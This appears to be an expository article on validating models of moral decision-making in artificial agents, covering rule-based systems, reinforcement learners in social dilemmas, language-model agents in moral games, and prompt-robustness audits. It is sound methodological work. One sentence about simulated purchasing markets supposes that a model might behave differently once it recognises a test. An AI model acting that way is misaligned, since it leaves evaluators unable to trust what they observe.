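# Testing Models of Moral Decision-Making in Artificial Agents Against Empirical Data

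## What is being tested, and what counts as a test

A computational model of moral decision-making is an explicit procedure that turns a description of a situation into a moral judgement or a choice. Researchers build such models for artificial agents, which are programs or robots that select actions, such as a care robot deciding whether to press a patient about a missed pill, or an unmanned aircraft choosing between a collision and a breach of the rules of the air. The field is usually called machine ethics. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the field for systems that had been built, or described in enough detail to build, and found 49 papers on 48 machines. Later work has added agents that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage.

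Researchers usually test such a model in a simulation they wrote themselves. A robot that avoids every accident there has avoided only the accidents its maker thought of. Whether the result applies to actual people, a hospital ward or questions of right and wrong depends on evidence from outside the simulation and on what the researcher is claiming. Papers are often vague about the claim, partly because the word "model" can refer to very different things.

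### Three things that go by the name "model"

A **judgement model** describes how people judge. Suppose a psychologist asks volunteers to rate, from 0 to 10, how much blame someone deserves in a series of short stories, and then writes down the formula

blame = w₁ × severity of the harm + w₂ × intent,

where intent is 1 if the person meant the harm and 0 otherwise, and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from the volunteers' ratings. The formula succeeds if it predicts what people say, including the cases where people are unfair.

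A **decision procedure** is the part of an agent that chooses its actions. One example is Anderson and Anderson's GenEth, which *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes in a survey of working systems. GenEth uses the verdicts of professional ethicists to learn how to compare two actions. Each action gets a score on every relevant ethical feature, such as privacy or patient safety, and the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. Inequalities then divide the possible differences into regions, each with a preferred action. An action that is much worse for privacy but slightly better for safety might be preferred in one region but not in the next. The developers later connected GenEth to a simulator of small humanoid Nao robots, where it chose among six actions, including recharging, reminding a patient to take medication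 and notifying an overseer.

In a **simulated population**, many agents interact and the researcher studies the pattern across the group, so no single agent has to be informative on its own. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that build such populations from language model agents. Ren and colleagues, for instance, built a sandbox society to study how social norms emerge and how they enter the agents' decisions.

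Tolmeijer and colleagues kept these apart by excluding accounts of human moral judgement that nobody could implement, as well as simulations that only let ethics emerge among artificial agents. In practice, one kind of object can turn into another. The blame formula becomes a decision procedure once someone uses it to choose a robot's actions. It then needs a new test, because predicting people's prejudices accurately counts as success in psychology but may be a fault in a robot.

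### How the agents reach a decision

A rule-based agent applies conditions that someone wrote down. In ETHAN, another system in Dennis and Fisher's survey, a planner (software that assembles sequences of actions) proposes several plans for an unmanned aircraft, noting which ethical principles each would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or "do not collide with aircraft". A written policy for the current context ranks the plans by their violations, and the agent takes the least bad one. Rules can also be arithmetical. The "consequence engine" of Winfield and colleagues predicts the results of each move a robot could make, scores them on measures such as how close a human comes to danger and how close the robot comes to its goal, and picks the move with the highest weighted sum. In both systems, a reader can work out the choice in advance from the rules and the inputs.

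A reinforcement learning agent has no such rules to begin with. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that pay. In Q-learning, a standard version of the method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

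Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in it. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and η sets the size of the correction. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Moral considerations can enter through the reward. For example, a designer might subtract ten points whenever a care robot overrides a refusal. The trained program then has lower estimates for overriding refusals, but no explicit rule that refusals matter. Dennis and Fisher are sceptical of methods that maximise a single value, because human well-being is hard to capture in a function.

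In a language model agent, an ordinary program assembles a text containing a role, some stored memories, the situation and often the available actions. The language model continues this text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, and the program reads an action out of the reply. Larooij and Törnberg describe the usual parts of such an agent as a persona, a memory module and a planning module. Researchers write the persona by hand, generate it with AI or derive it from data about people. The same text can lead to different choices on different runs, and nobody can trace a given answer through the model's billions of parameters. The reply may well include reasons, but the same process generates them, so a researcher cannot assume that they caused the choice.

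### Five claims

A paper about the care robot and a patient who refuses a dose could make any of five claims, and evidence for one claim may be useless for another.

One claim to test is that the program follows its specification, for example that a robot notifies an overseer after two refusals. Formal verification can settle this. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) defines it as assessing whether a specification in formal logic is true of a system. This is written M ⊨ φ, meaning that the property φ holds in the formal model M of the system. A model checker establishes this by going through every possible execution, and some checkers work directly on the program itself. Dennis and colleagues verified in this way that ETHAN obeys its policy, which means that it picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

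That result holds for every run, but it takes the policy and the inputs as given. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), an account of the method, gives the example of a property that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, where a "belief" is a statement that the program stores. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property while in the wrong room. The inputs are also a weak spot in the ethical machines. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies either established the facts by very simple means or had some oracle supply them.

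*A mechanism can produce an outcome.* Someone might simulate a ward in which robots override refusals, and find that the simulated patients stop reporting symptoms. One run of a correct program is enough to show that the mechanism can have this effect. It doesn't show that the mechanism operates in any real ward because, as Larooij and Törnberg note, different mechanisms may generate the same pattern (equifinality). Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind at about the right strength in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, which simulates the market for AI benchmarks with developers, funders, a regulator and 51 consumer segments. In their runs, withholding a benchmark's questions narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. They call the simulation a hypothesis generator and leave it to empirical work to test whether real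 markets behave that way.

To test the claim that *the model describes how people decide*, the researcher needs data on people's answers or behavior in cases that weren't used to build the model. Even good predictions leave open whether people reason the way the model does. The blame formula might match every rating even if nobody who read the stories did anything like multiplying and adding.

Testing a claim about how an agent will behave in use requires a record of the robot at work, or a field test under similar conditions, because real patients mumble, change their minds and have relatives who answer for them. Survey data on what people think about refusals, however good, cannot replace this evidence.

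To test whether an agent decides well, a researcher needs a reference standard, which is a set of answers that count as correct, and a reason to accept it. Arkoudas and colleagues proposed one such test, which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as an "ethical Turing test". It compares the action the machine prefers in a dilemma with the one an ethicist would choose. A match shows that the machine agrees with that ethicist, but whose answers should be the standard is disputed. Dennis and Fisher start from the observation that there is no consensus on the nature of morality or on how to decide between competing rules.

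### Verification, validation and calibration

Researchers can borrow the general vocabulary from engineering, where people have had to decide for decades whether to trust simulations. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) gives the standard definitions. Verification means making sure that the computer program and its implementation are correct, which involves comparing the program with its design. Validation means showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended application within the domain where it is supposed to apply. For most of the claims above, this requires comparing the model's output with something the modeller did not write.

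Calibration means setting a model's parameters from data. Suppose the psychologist has ratings for 200 stories and uses 150 of them to find the weights in the blame formula. A close fit to those 150 does not test the formula, because she chose the weights to produce it. The other 50 are held-out data, and the formula's predictions for them can fail. Sargent lists splitting the data this way among his validation techniques. But if she checks the formula's score on the 50, adjusts the formula and checks again, the 50 have become calibration data too.

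Language models complicate both steps. In a preprint version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that calibration in this literature is mostly prompt engineering, in which researchers reword the instructions until the agents look believable, with no data to constrain the result. The other problem is leakage, because a language model's training text includes scientific papers, and an agent that "replicates" a famous experiment may be reproducing the published finding. Keeping data out of the researcher's own fitting does not help if the company that trained the model already included them.

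### Accurate enough for what?

No model is accurate about everything, so Sargent defines validity relative to a model's purpose. A model has operational validity if its output "has the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" over the domain where the researcher means to apply it. He wants researchers to set the acceptable range of accuracy before development starts or very early on, and to judge validity separately for each question the model is supposed to answer.

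For the blame formula, the requirement might read

| mean predicted blame − mean rated blame | ≤ 0.5

on the ten-point scale, for each type of story. That would do for a study of average opinion. For a robot that has to anticipate how one particular patient will react it would be nearly useless, since the average can be right while most individual predictions are wrong. Sargent is strict about failures: insufficient accuracy under a single set of conditions within the intended domain makes the model invalid, while success under many sets does not guarantee it everywhere.

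A statistical test can reject a valid model, with probability α, or accept an invalid one, with probability β. Sargent calls these the model builder's risk and the model user's risk, and he regards the user's risk as the one that must stay small. When a paper reports "no significant difference" between an agent and a dozen human raters, β is large for moderate differences, because a test with so few raters will seldom detect them. Such a result is therefore weak evidence for the model.

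Which outputs to check also depends on the model's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg's preprint gives the example of simulated social media, where the aim is usually to learn how a platform's algorithms affect its users, but the validation tends to check whether the posts read like human posts. That check is relevant only if the algorithm responds to writing style. The same problem arises when a paper makes a claim about a moral agent's choices but checks whether its explanations sound humane.

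A test also depends on whether anyone can collect the data. According to Sargent, the main factor in operational validity is whether the system is observable, and a high degree of confidence is usually not possible without observations of it. Researchers can observe people's judgements by asking for them, and an agent's conduct in use once somebody deploys it. The moral correctness of a decision is not observable in this sense, so every study that scores it uses somebody's verdict instead.

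### Sorting the evidence

Larooij and Törnberg sort methods of validation by two distinctions. External methods draw on something outside the model, such as data or human judges, while internal methods examine the model's own coherence and behaviour. Subjective methods rest on somebody's assessment, and objective ones on a statistical or other formal comparison. Human judges who rate an output are external and subjective. A sensitivity analysis, in which the researcher varies the parameters to see whether the result survives, is internal and objective. Applied to moral decision-making, the scheme gives roughly this:

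| Kind of evidence | Internal or external | Subjective or objective |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking of the agent's code | Internal | Objective |
| Repeated simulation runs, sensitivity analysis | Internal | Objective |
| People's stated judgements | External | Objective, if a statistic compares them with the model's output |
| People's behaviour when something is at stake | External | Objective, on the same condition |
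| Expert verdicts from before the test | External | Objective scoring against a standard that rests on opinion |
| Blind ratings of the agent's outputs | External | Subjective |
| Records of real interactions | External | Objective for counts, subjective where readers grade the conversations |
| Tests of the reasons behind a decision | Mixed | Mostly objective |

Larooij and Törnberg treat the labels as rough guides. "Objective" describes the comparison, not the data. The data may be a survey of moral opinions, but anyone can repeat the calculation of how far the model's output is from the survey. Hiding from raters whether a human or a machine wrote an answer (blinding) removes one source of bias, but the rating is still a matter of judgement.

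The tests in the internal rows are the weakest as validation. According to the preprint, it is debatable whether internal tests validate a model or only verify that it basically works. Model checking is verification by definition, but tests of reasons are harder to classify. A researcher might change the colour of the patient's pyjamas, then change whether the patient understood the question, and see which change alters the robot's decision. The researcher examines only the agent, but relies on an assumption from outside it that the patient's understanding matters and pyjama colour does not.

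## What simulation can show without outside data

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained simple learning agents on rewards based on moral theories and had them play games against each other. The study used no data about people, so it is a good test of what a simulation can show on its own. Readers can also check most of the arithmetic by hand.

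In each game, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player who cares only about points does better by defecting whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so two such players get 2 each when they could have had 3.

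Tennant and colleagues say a player here may defect out of greed, when the other player cooperates, or out of fear, when the other might defect. Their two other games each remove one of these motives. In the volunteer's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 point, while a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2, so only greed is left. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points, more than the 4 for exploiting a cooperator, so only fear is left.

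### Six agents and their rewards

Every agent learns by Q-learning, keeping one estimate for each action in each situation. A situation is only what the two players did in the previous round. This gives four situations with two actions each, so an agent learns only eight numbers, all starting at zero. The step size is 0.01 and the discount 0.9. Each pair of agents plays 10,000 rounds, choosing entirely at random at first, then gradually less so until their choices depend only on the estimates. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every pairing.

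The agents differ only in their reward. The Selfish agent receives its own points from the game. For the other five, write r for the agent's own points in a round and r′ for the opponent's:

- Utilitarian: r + r′
- Deontological: −5 for defecting right after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0
- Virtue-equality: 1 − |r − r′| / (r + r′)
- Virtue-kindness: 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0
- Virtue-mixed: β × (the equality reward) + (1 − β) × (the kindness reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), with β = 0.5

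The agents are named after ethical systems that they implement only in very simplified forms, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge. A "deontological" agent, for example, follows one norm, which is not to defect against someone who has just cooperated.

### What the reward settles in advance

Before running a simulation, one can calculate each reward for the four possible outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma round. This table omits the Deontological reward because it depends on the previous round.

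| Agent / opponent | Points | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cooperates / defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defects / defects | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the Utilitarian agent, cooperating is best whatever the opponent does. The two players' total payoff in this game is 4 plus the number who cooperate, so cooperating gives 6 rather than 5 if the opponent cooperates, and 5 rather than 4 if the opponent defects. Defecting could raise the total over time only if it made the opponent cooperate more often later, and no sensible opponent behaves like that. Cooperating also gives the higher total in the other two games: 8 against 7 and 7 against 2 in the volunteer's dilemma, and 10 against 5 and 5 against 4 in the stag hunt.

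The kindness reward gives the agent 5 for cooperating in any game, whatever the payoffs, so the choice of game doesn't affect what the agent should do. The mixed agent also does better by cooperating in every case (1 against 0.2, and 0.7 against 0.5).

The equality reward is 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, since either outcome leaves them equal, and 0.4 when they choose differently. An agent with this reward should match its opponent. Two such agents have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even though mutual defection leaves both poorer.

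Most of the results for the prisoner's dilemma follow from this. The Selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The Utilitarian, Deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected, so in all 100 runs they cooperated with each other and the Selfish agent exploited them. When two equality agents played each other, half of the runs ended in mutual defection. The experiment confirms that the learning rule can find these answers, but the Utilitarian agent's cooperation is hardly a discovery about utilitarianism.

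### What the learning runs add

The runs are informative when their results differ from those calculated from the rewards. An equality agent facing a reliable cooperator earns 1 by cooperating and 0.4 by defecting, so it should cooperate. But after 10,000 rounds, it was still exploiting cooperative opponents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that its estimates still hadn't settled. When they extended training to 50,000 rounds, the agent cooperated with the Utilitarian, Deontological and kindness agents in every run.

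The table suggests why this agent learns so slowly. Early in training the opponent moves at random, and against a random opponent both actions earn an average equality reward of 0.7. The agent can't learn anything useful until its opponent becomes predictable, and by then it rarely experiments. By contrast, a Utilitarian agent from the start averages 5.5 for cooperating and 4.5 for defecting.

This probably also explains a result about the mixed agent. Against an opponent who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 0.4β + (1 − β) and defecting is worth β, so the agent should defect once β exceeds 0.625. In the simulation, it protected itself only when β was above 0.8. The kindness part of the reward favours cooperation from the first round, while the equality part has no effect until later.

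Two other results are harder to explain. Tennant and colleagues also tested their agents against fixed strategies, including Tit for Tat, which repeats the other player's last move. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever with Tit for Tat is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points to a selfish player, while defecting forever is worth 4 + 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 22. A Selfish agent that had learned perfectly would cooperate, but the Selfish agent they tested defected in 100% of runs in the prisoner's dilemma.

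The Deontological agent's behavior is also puzzling. Once its opponent has defected, both actions are worth zero under the published formula, so its choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Against a fixed opponent that always defects, the agent defected in half the runs, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to this tie. The Selfish agent also always defects by the end of training, yet the Deontological agent cooperated with it in every run, and the formula doesn't explain the difference.

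The code is public and may contain innocent explanations. But these are questions of verification, about whether the program does what its description says, and researchers have to settle them before drawing conclusions about morality from the results.

### Four uses for a simulation

A single clear case in a simulation like this is enough to show that something is possible. By the usual measure of equality between two players, the equality agents produced less equality than the Utilitarian, Deontological, kindness and mixed agents in all three games. So rewarding an agent for equality can produce less equality than rewarding it for something else, at least with limited training.

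Simulation can also show what a set of assumptions implies. A harmless-sounding rule such as "reward equal outcomes" is perfectly satisfied when two players ruin each other equally. That case is simple enough to work out without a computer, but one with 30 agents, longer memories and changing partners wouldn't be. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, later moved from pairs to mixed populations, where such calculations quickly become unmanageable.

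Researchers can also legitimately use simulation to compare mechanisms, and it isolates causes more cleanly than almost any study of real people can. The Utilitarian and equality agents differ only in their reward, so any systematic difference between them within the simulation must come from the reward. Researchers can also hold the reward fixed and change the game. Two Selfish agents never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but they cooperated in 21% of runs of the volunteer's dilemma.

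Finally, the results suggest hypotheses. Tennant and colleagues wonder what would happen if agents could choose their partners, and whether equality agents would drive others away by occasionally exploiting them. They also propose using their platform to study agents that learn with people.

None of this tells us what real people would do, how a robot would behave on a ward, or which reward is morally right.

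### Why it stops there

One obstacle is equifinality, where different mechanisms produce the same outcome. In Tennant and colleagues' study, four different rewards produced the same behaviour. Someone who saw only the moves of two cooperating agents couldn't tell whether they were adding up both players' points, obeying a norm or collecting a bonus for being nice. The equally weighted mixed agent was practically indistinguishable from the pure kindness agent in all three games.

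The four agents would not all behave the same way in a different game. Suppose an exploiter gets 8 points and the victim 0, while mutual cooperation still pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but exploiting a cooperator now produces a total of 8 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. The Utilitarian agent should therefore exploit a reliable cooperator, while the kindness agent should keep cooperating. A researcher can always look for such a case inside a simulation, because she wrote the rewards and knows which mechanisms she has to distinguish. With a person, or an agent whose workings nobody can read, she doesn't know how many candidate mechanisms there are. Behaviour observed in three games rules out only the mechanisms that would have produced different behaviour in those games.

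Another problem is that the researchers chose the parameters, including the 10,000 training rounds, the discount and the bonus of 5. Tennant and colleagues chose 5 because it is about as large as the biggest payoff and so sends a strong signal. That is reasonable, but it isn't based on how much kindness matters to people. Different parameters might produce a different result, and no fact outside the program makes 10,000 rounds of training more correct than 50,000.

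Environments can also encode the moral answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the modeller decides that one action is called "cooperate" and that it benefits the other player, so the situation has been given a moral interpretation before the agent acts. The scoring can be circular too. Tennant and colleagues measured collective welfare by adding up both players' points over all the rounds, which is identical to the Utilitarian reward accumulated over time. Their equality measure is likewise identical to the accumulated equality reward. They acknowledge this, and the overlap makes the failure of the equality agents more striking. But a good score on these measures shows only that an agent achieved what the modeller rewarded, or something equivalent, not that the modeller rewarded the right thing.

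### The philosophical argument

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the classic case against reading too much into models. The paper argues that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, where "verify" means to establish that the model is true. This is a much stronger demand than the engineer's check that a program is correct. Such proof is possible only in closed systems, such as logic and mathematics, where all the relevant facts are given. Natural systems are open, because their inputs are never completely known and something the modeller left out may turn out to matter.

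A model that agrees with observations may still be wrong. Other models may predict the same observations, and two errors inside the model may have cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that data can confirm a model to some degree but never validate it, meaning establish that it is true, and that models are mainly valuable for helping people think and showing where more data would be useful.

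The game in the payoff example is a closed system, so one can prove that cooperating maximises the sum of the points, and no future observation will overturn that proof. To apply the proof to a hospital ward, one would also have to show that the ward resembles the game, because a ward is an open system, where patients have relatives, staff change shifts and people behave differently once they know what the robot does.

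This argument may rule out too much, though, because all theories about open systems are underdetermined to some extent, including those that rest on careful experiments, and we still rely on many of them. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science who has written mostly about climate models, offers a more usable standard. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), she argues that we should evaluate whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which also depends on who is using it and how. A model can be adequate in this sense even if it is false in many ways.

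By this standard, Tennant and colleagues' simulation is adequate for showing that an equality reward can leave two learning agents stuck in mutual defection. Nobody has shown that it is adequate for choosing a care robot's reward, and more runs of the same program wouldn't help. Sargent's rule from engineering, that validity depends on intended use, is much the same. Parker adds that a researcher who cites a good fit to some data has to explain why that fit bears on the purpose at hand.

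Parker also defends simulations against the charge that they aren't real experiments. In *Does Matter Really Matter?* (2009), she describes an experiment as an activity in which someone intervenes on a system to see how its properties change. A researcher who changes a setting and reruns a program does this to a programmed computer. The researcher directly learns how the computer behaves, which may be surprising. To conclude anything about the world, the researcher needs the computer to be similar to the target system in relevant ways. The same is true of laboratory experiments, such as those that use mice to learn about human patients. Some philosophers hold that experiments have an advantage because they use the same material as the target. Parker replies that sharing a material is only one kind of similarity, and not always the relevant one.

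Her defence is stronger for artificial agents than for most subjects, because the simulation often contains the actual thing being studied, which a simulation of a storm does not. If a company plans to deploy a particular language model as a purchasing agent, testing that model in an invented market is an experiment on the real model, and only the market is simulated. The doubt is then whether invented competitors, invented contracts and typed descriptions of harm lead the agent to act as it would with real competitors, contracts and harm. It might also behave differently because it recognises the situation as a test.

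### Proof and sensitivity analysis

A researcher without outside data can still establish more firmly how the simulated model behaves, and formal proof is the strongest tool for this. In 100 independent runs, Tennant and colleagues never saw a Utilitarian agent exploit anyone. But if the true rate were 3% of runs, a set of 100 would still show no exploitation about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A model checker removes this sampling uncertainty because it covers every possible run of the model.

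A trained agent with eight numbers is easy to check. To prove that it cooperates whenever the opponent cooperated in the last round, one looks up the two situations in which the opponent cooperated and reads off the preferred action in each. The proof covers only that agent, because another training run might end differently. Proving something about training itself is harder. In *Q-learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the method finds the best actions under certain conditions, including a fixed environment, endless exploration and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem doesn't cover Tennant and colleagues' agents, which have a constant step size, limited training and, in the main experiments, an opponent that is also learning.

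Rule-based agents suit formal proof better because their code already contains the policy. For example, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) verified the ETHAN aircraft agent in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. But the proof takes the written ranking of principles as given. If someone had ranked collisions with people as less serious than breaches of the rules of the air, the agent would follow that ranking, and the checker would confirm that it did.

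Sensitivity analysis is less conclusive but can be applied to almost any model. Tennant and colleagues found that changing the step size made no difference when two Selfish agents played each other, but changing the exploration rate had a large effect. When agents explored in a constant 5% of rounds instead of starting at 100%, pairs of Utilitarian agents no longer cooperated reliably. Each of the four possible combinations of moves occurred about a quarter of the time, even though cooperating was still the best action in every situation. Deontological and kindness agents cooperated as before.

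According to the report of this experiment, early experience explains the result, because the agents settled on whatever worked at first and never left it. The starting values probably play a part too. All estimates begin at zero, and every outcome gives a Utilitarian agent at least 4 points, so whichever action it tries first quickly looks better than the alternative. Subtracting 6 points from every outcome would not change the agent's moral ranking, but every outcome except mutual cooperation would become a loss, and the agent would have a reason to keep trying other actions. The difference between "utilitarian" and "deontological" agents at low exploration may therefore have more to do with where zero falls on the reward scale than with ethics. Without the sensitivity analysis, a reader might have mistaken this difference for a finding about moral theories.

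### Language model agents in moral dilemmas

Language models are too large and opaque for this kind of proof, so researchers have to rely on repeated trials. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, ran such trials on nine models from that period. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to pay into a shared pool. With N players, a player with endowment E who contributes c receives

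E − c + a × (total contributions) / N

where a is larger than 1 but smaller than N. The group gains from every contribution, but each contributor gets back less than she paid in.

The researchers presented each game in a neutral version and in three moral contexts. In one, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing companies decide whether to make a household cleaner with a cheap but environmentally harmful formula. In the third, rival AI companies decide whether to train on data that violates their users' privacy. The agents received no explicit goal. Their opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half of the set-ups the simulation ended early if the agent earned too little. The 2 games, 4 framings, 2 opponents and 2 survival conditions gave 32 set-ups, each run with five random seeds.

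The morality score is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share of the endowment it contributed.

| Model | Neutral version (%) | Moral contexts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8 | 30.1 |
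| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when the story had moral content, and every model earned less as a result. The increase in cooperation ranged from about 8 percentage points for Qwen3 to 48 for GPT-4o. Most models behaved best in the contract story, worse in the cleaner story and worst in the story about users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues find this order notable because breaking the contract harms only the partner, while bad behavior in the other two stories harms outsiders. They suggest that the agents may be responding to the relationship between the players, who are partners in the contract story and competitors in the others. The design can't separate the effect of this relationship from the effects of other differences between the stories.

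All models also scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and lower when their survival was at stake. To see which conditions mattered most, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each agent's score from the set-up. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the opponent's behaviour mattered most. For Llama 3.3, the statistical model explained only 26% of the variance in scores, so most of its behaviour depended on something other than these conditions.

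The experiment is decent evidence that a moral description changes these nine models' choices in these games. The word "morality" needs more care, because the score counts cooperation as moral by definition, even with a partner who defects in every round. Backmann and colleagues ask whether a partner's breach of contract justifies breaking it in return, but their metric scores such retaliation as immoral. An agent that cooperates first and then copies its partner would score only a little over 50%, since half of its partners always defect. An agent that chooses at random would also score about 50%, as would one that always cooperates in one game and never in the other. The average score doesn't distinguish between these agents, so this is another case of equifinality. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) raises the same problem for this kind of research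 in general, noting that a cooperation rate might be a stable property of a model, an artefact of the payoffs and the framing, or the result of some other strategic rule.

The privacy story also shows how much the payoffs leave out. If both companies respect privacy, they split the users evenly. If one cheats, it gets 75% and the other gets 25%. The total is the same, so Tennant and colleagues' Utilitarian agent, which adds up the players' payoffs, would rate cheating a company that plays fair as no worse than cooperating with it. The people whose privacy is at stake appear only in the text, not in the payoffs, so the language model has to learn about them there.

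### Robustness audits

If wording can affect results this much, researchers need to know which wordings matter. Backmann and colleagues tested three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two set-ups on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The morality score changed by an average of 1.8 percentage points, which is reassuring, but the test covered only two models and two set-ups.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the format of a prompt can change how much agents cooperate. The agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a persona that told them to be strategic and maximise their payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the bullet list produced 76 percentage points less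 cooperation than the paragraph. In the same test, the gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game had little effect.

The studies changed different things in different models, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that a single check isn't enough to assume robustness. For example, someone who had tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that the format of a persona is harmless.

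Other recent work is similarly mixed. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), cooperation stayed about the same when the researchers changed the payoff numbers, but fell when they described the other player in terms of differences instead of similarities. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines robustness as making the same choices when the wording changes but the payoffs don't. It estimates that, across three models and four games, cooperation is 31 percentage points higher when the story is about sharing with a friend than when it is about business. This estimate is rough because the paper ran no new experiments. It reconstructed rates that others had published and shrank them by 30% as a precaution.

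For moral decisions, however, it isn't obvious that an agent should ignore the wording. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two sets of instructions for the same payoffs. One offers the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other offers "Cooperate fairly with the other person" and "Exploit the other person for personal gain". Ye and colleagues tested a moralised framing and found that it consistently raised cooperation. One could call this fragility, since the payoffs are identical, or say that the agent learns from the second wording that defecting is exploitation and that a decent agent ought to take this into account. Changing a persona from a paragraph to a list is different, because no moral theory treats formatting as relevant.

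Ye and colleagues propose an audit that allows for this distinction. The researcher states the claim, decides which variations are relevant to it and which are only implementation details, and tests both kinds. If the result changes with a relevant condition, the claim has to be limited to the conditions where it holds. If the result changes with an irrelevant one, it depends on the implementation and can't support the claim. More ambitious claims should get more testing. Using a simulation to generate hypotheses requires only a check that the result isn't due to a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens requires varying the agents, their memory and how they interact, and policy advice requires the most testing.

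Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, set stricter standards. Even for exploratory work, they ask that the pattern be falsifiable and stable across random seeds, paraphrases and different models. To explain causes, they would accept language models only as limited parts of a simulation whose other mechanisms anyone can inspect, and only if the language model explains more than a simple rule would. They also warn of "physics washing", where a rigorous simulated environment makes an untested model of behaviour look more credible than it is. Payoff equations can have this effect because they define the points exactly but provide no evidence that the agent resembles a real person.

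One objection to audits is that all methods are sensitive to something, including surveys and laboratory experiments. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that those fields have developed routines for dealing with it. Another objection is that audits require many simulations. Testing every combination of five personas, five framings and four models, with 30 seeds for each combination, already takes 3,000, so a small laboratory will have to pick the variations most likely to overturn its claim and report which ones it skipped.

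A more serious objection is that language models aren't people, so no amount of robustness can turn their behaviour into evidence about people. Ye and colleagues answer that claims which survive an audit deserve more weight than claims which don't, even if they remain weaker than evidence from human subjects. That seems right, but an audit can only remove bad results, and a model's behaviour can be stable and still differ from people's. In Backmann and colleagues' neutral games, Qwen3-235B never cooperated, whatever the game or opponent. That result is very robust, but it gives no indication of what a person would have done in the same position.

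## How often published models are tested against outside evidence

Six literature reviews give a rough idea of how often researchers compare their models with outside evidence. The reviewers mostly studied other questions, such as which ethical theories researchers implement, so their categories fit this question imperfectly.

### Machines with explicit ethics

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues covers the older, mostly rule-based part of the field. They searched eight databases, got 706 results and kept 37. Following up references and other work by the same authors brought the total to 49. They recorded whether and how each paper evaluated its machine. In their classification, a test compares the machine's output with the views of experts, the views of non-experts or a set of laws. A proof shows that the machine meets a specification. An informal evaluation walks through one or more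 example scenarios, or just reports that the results look reasonable.

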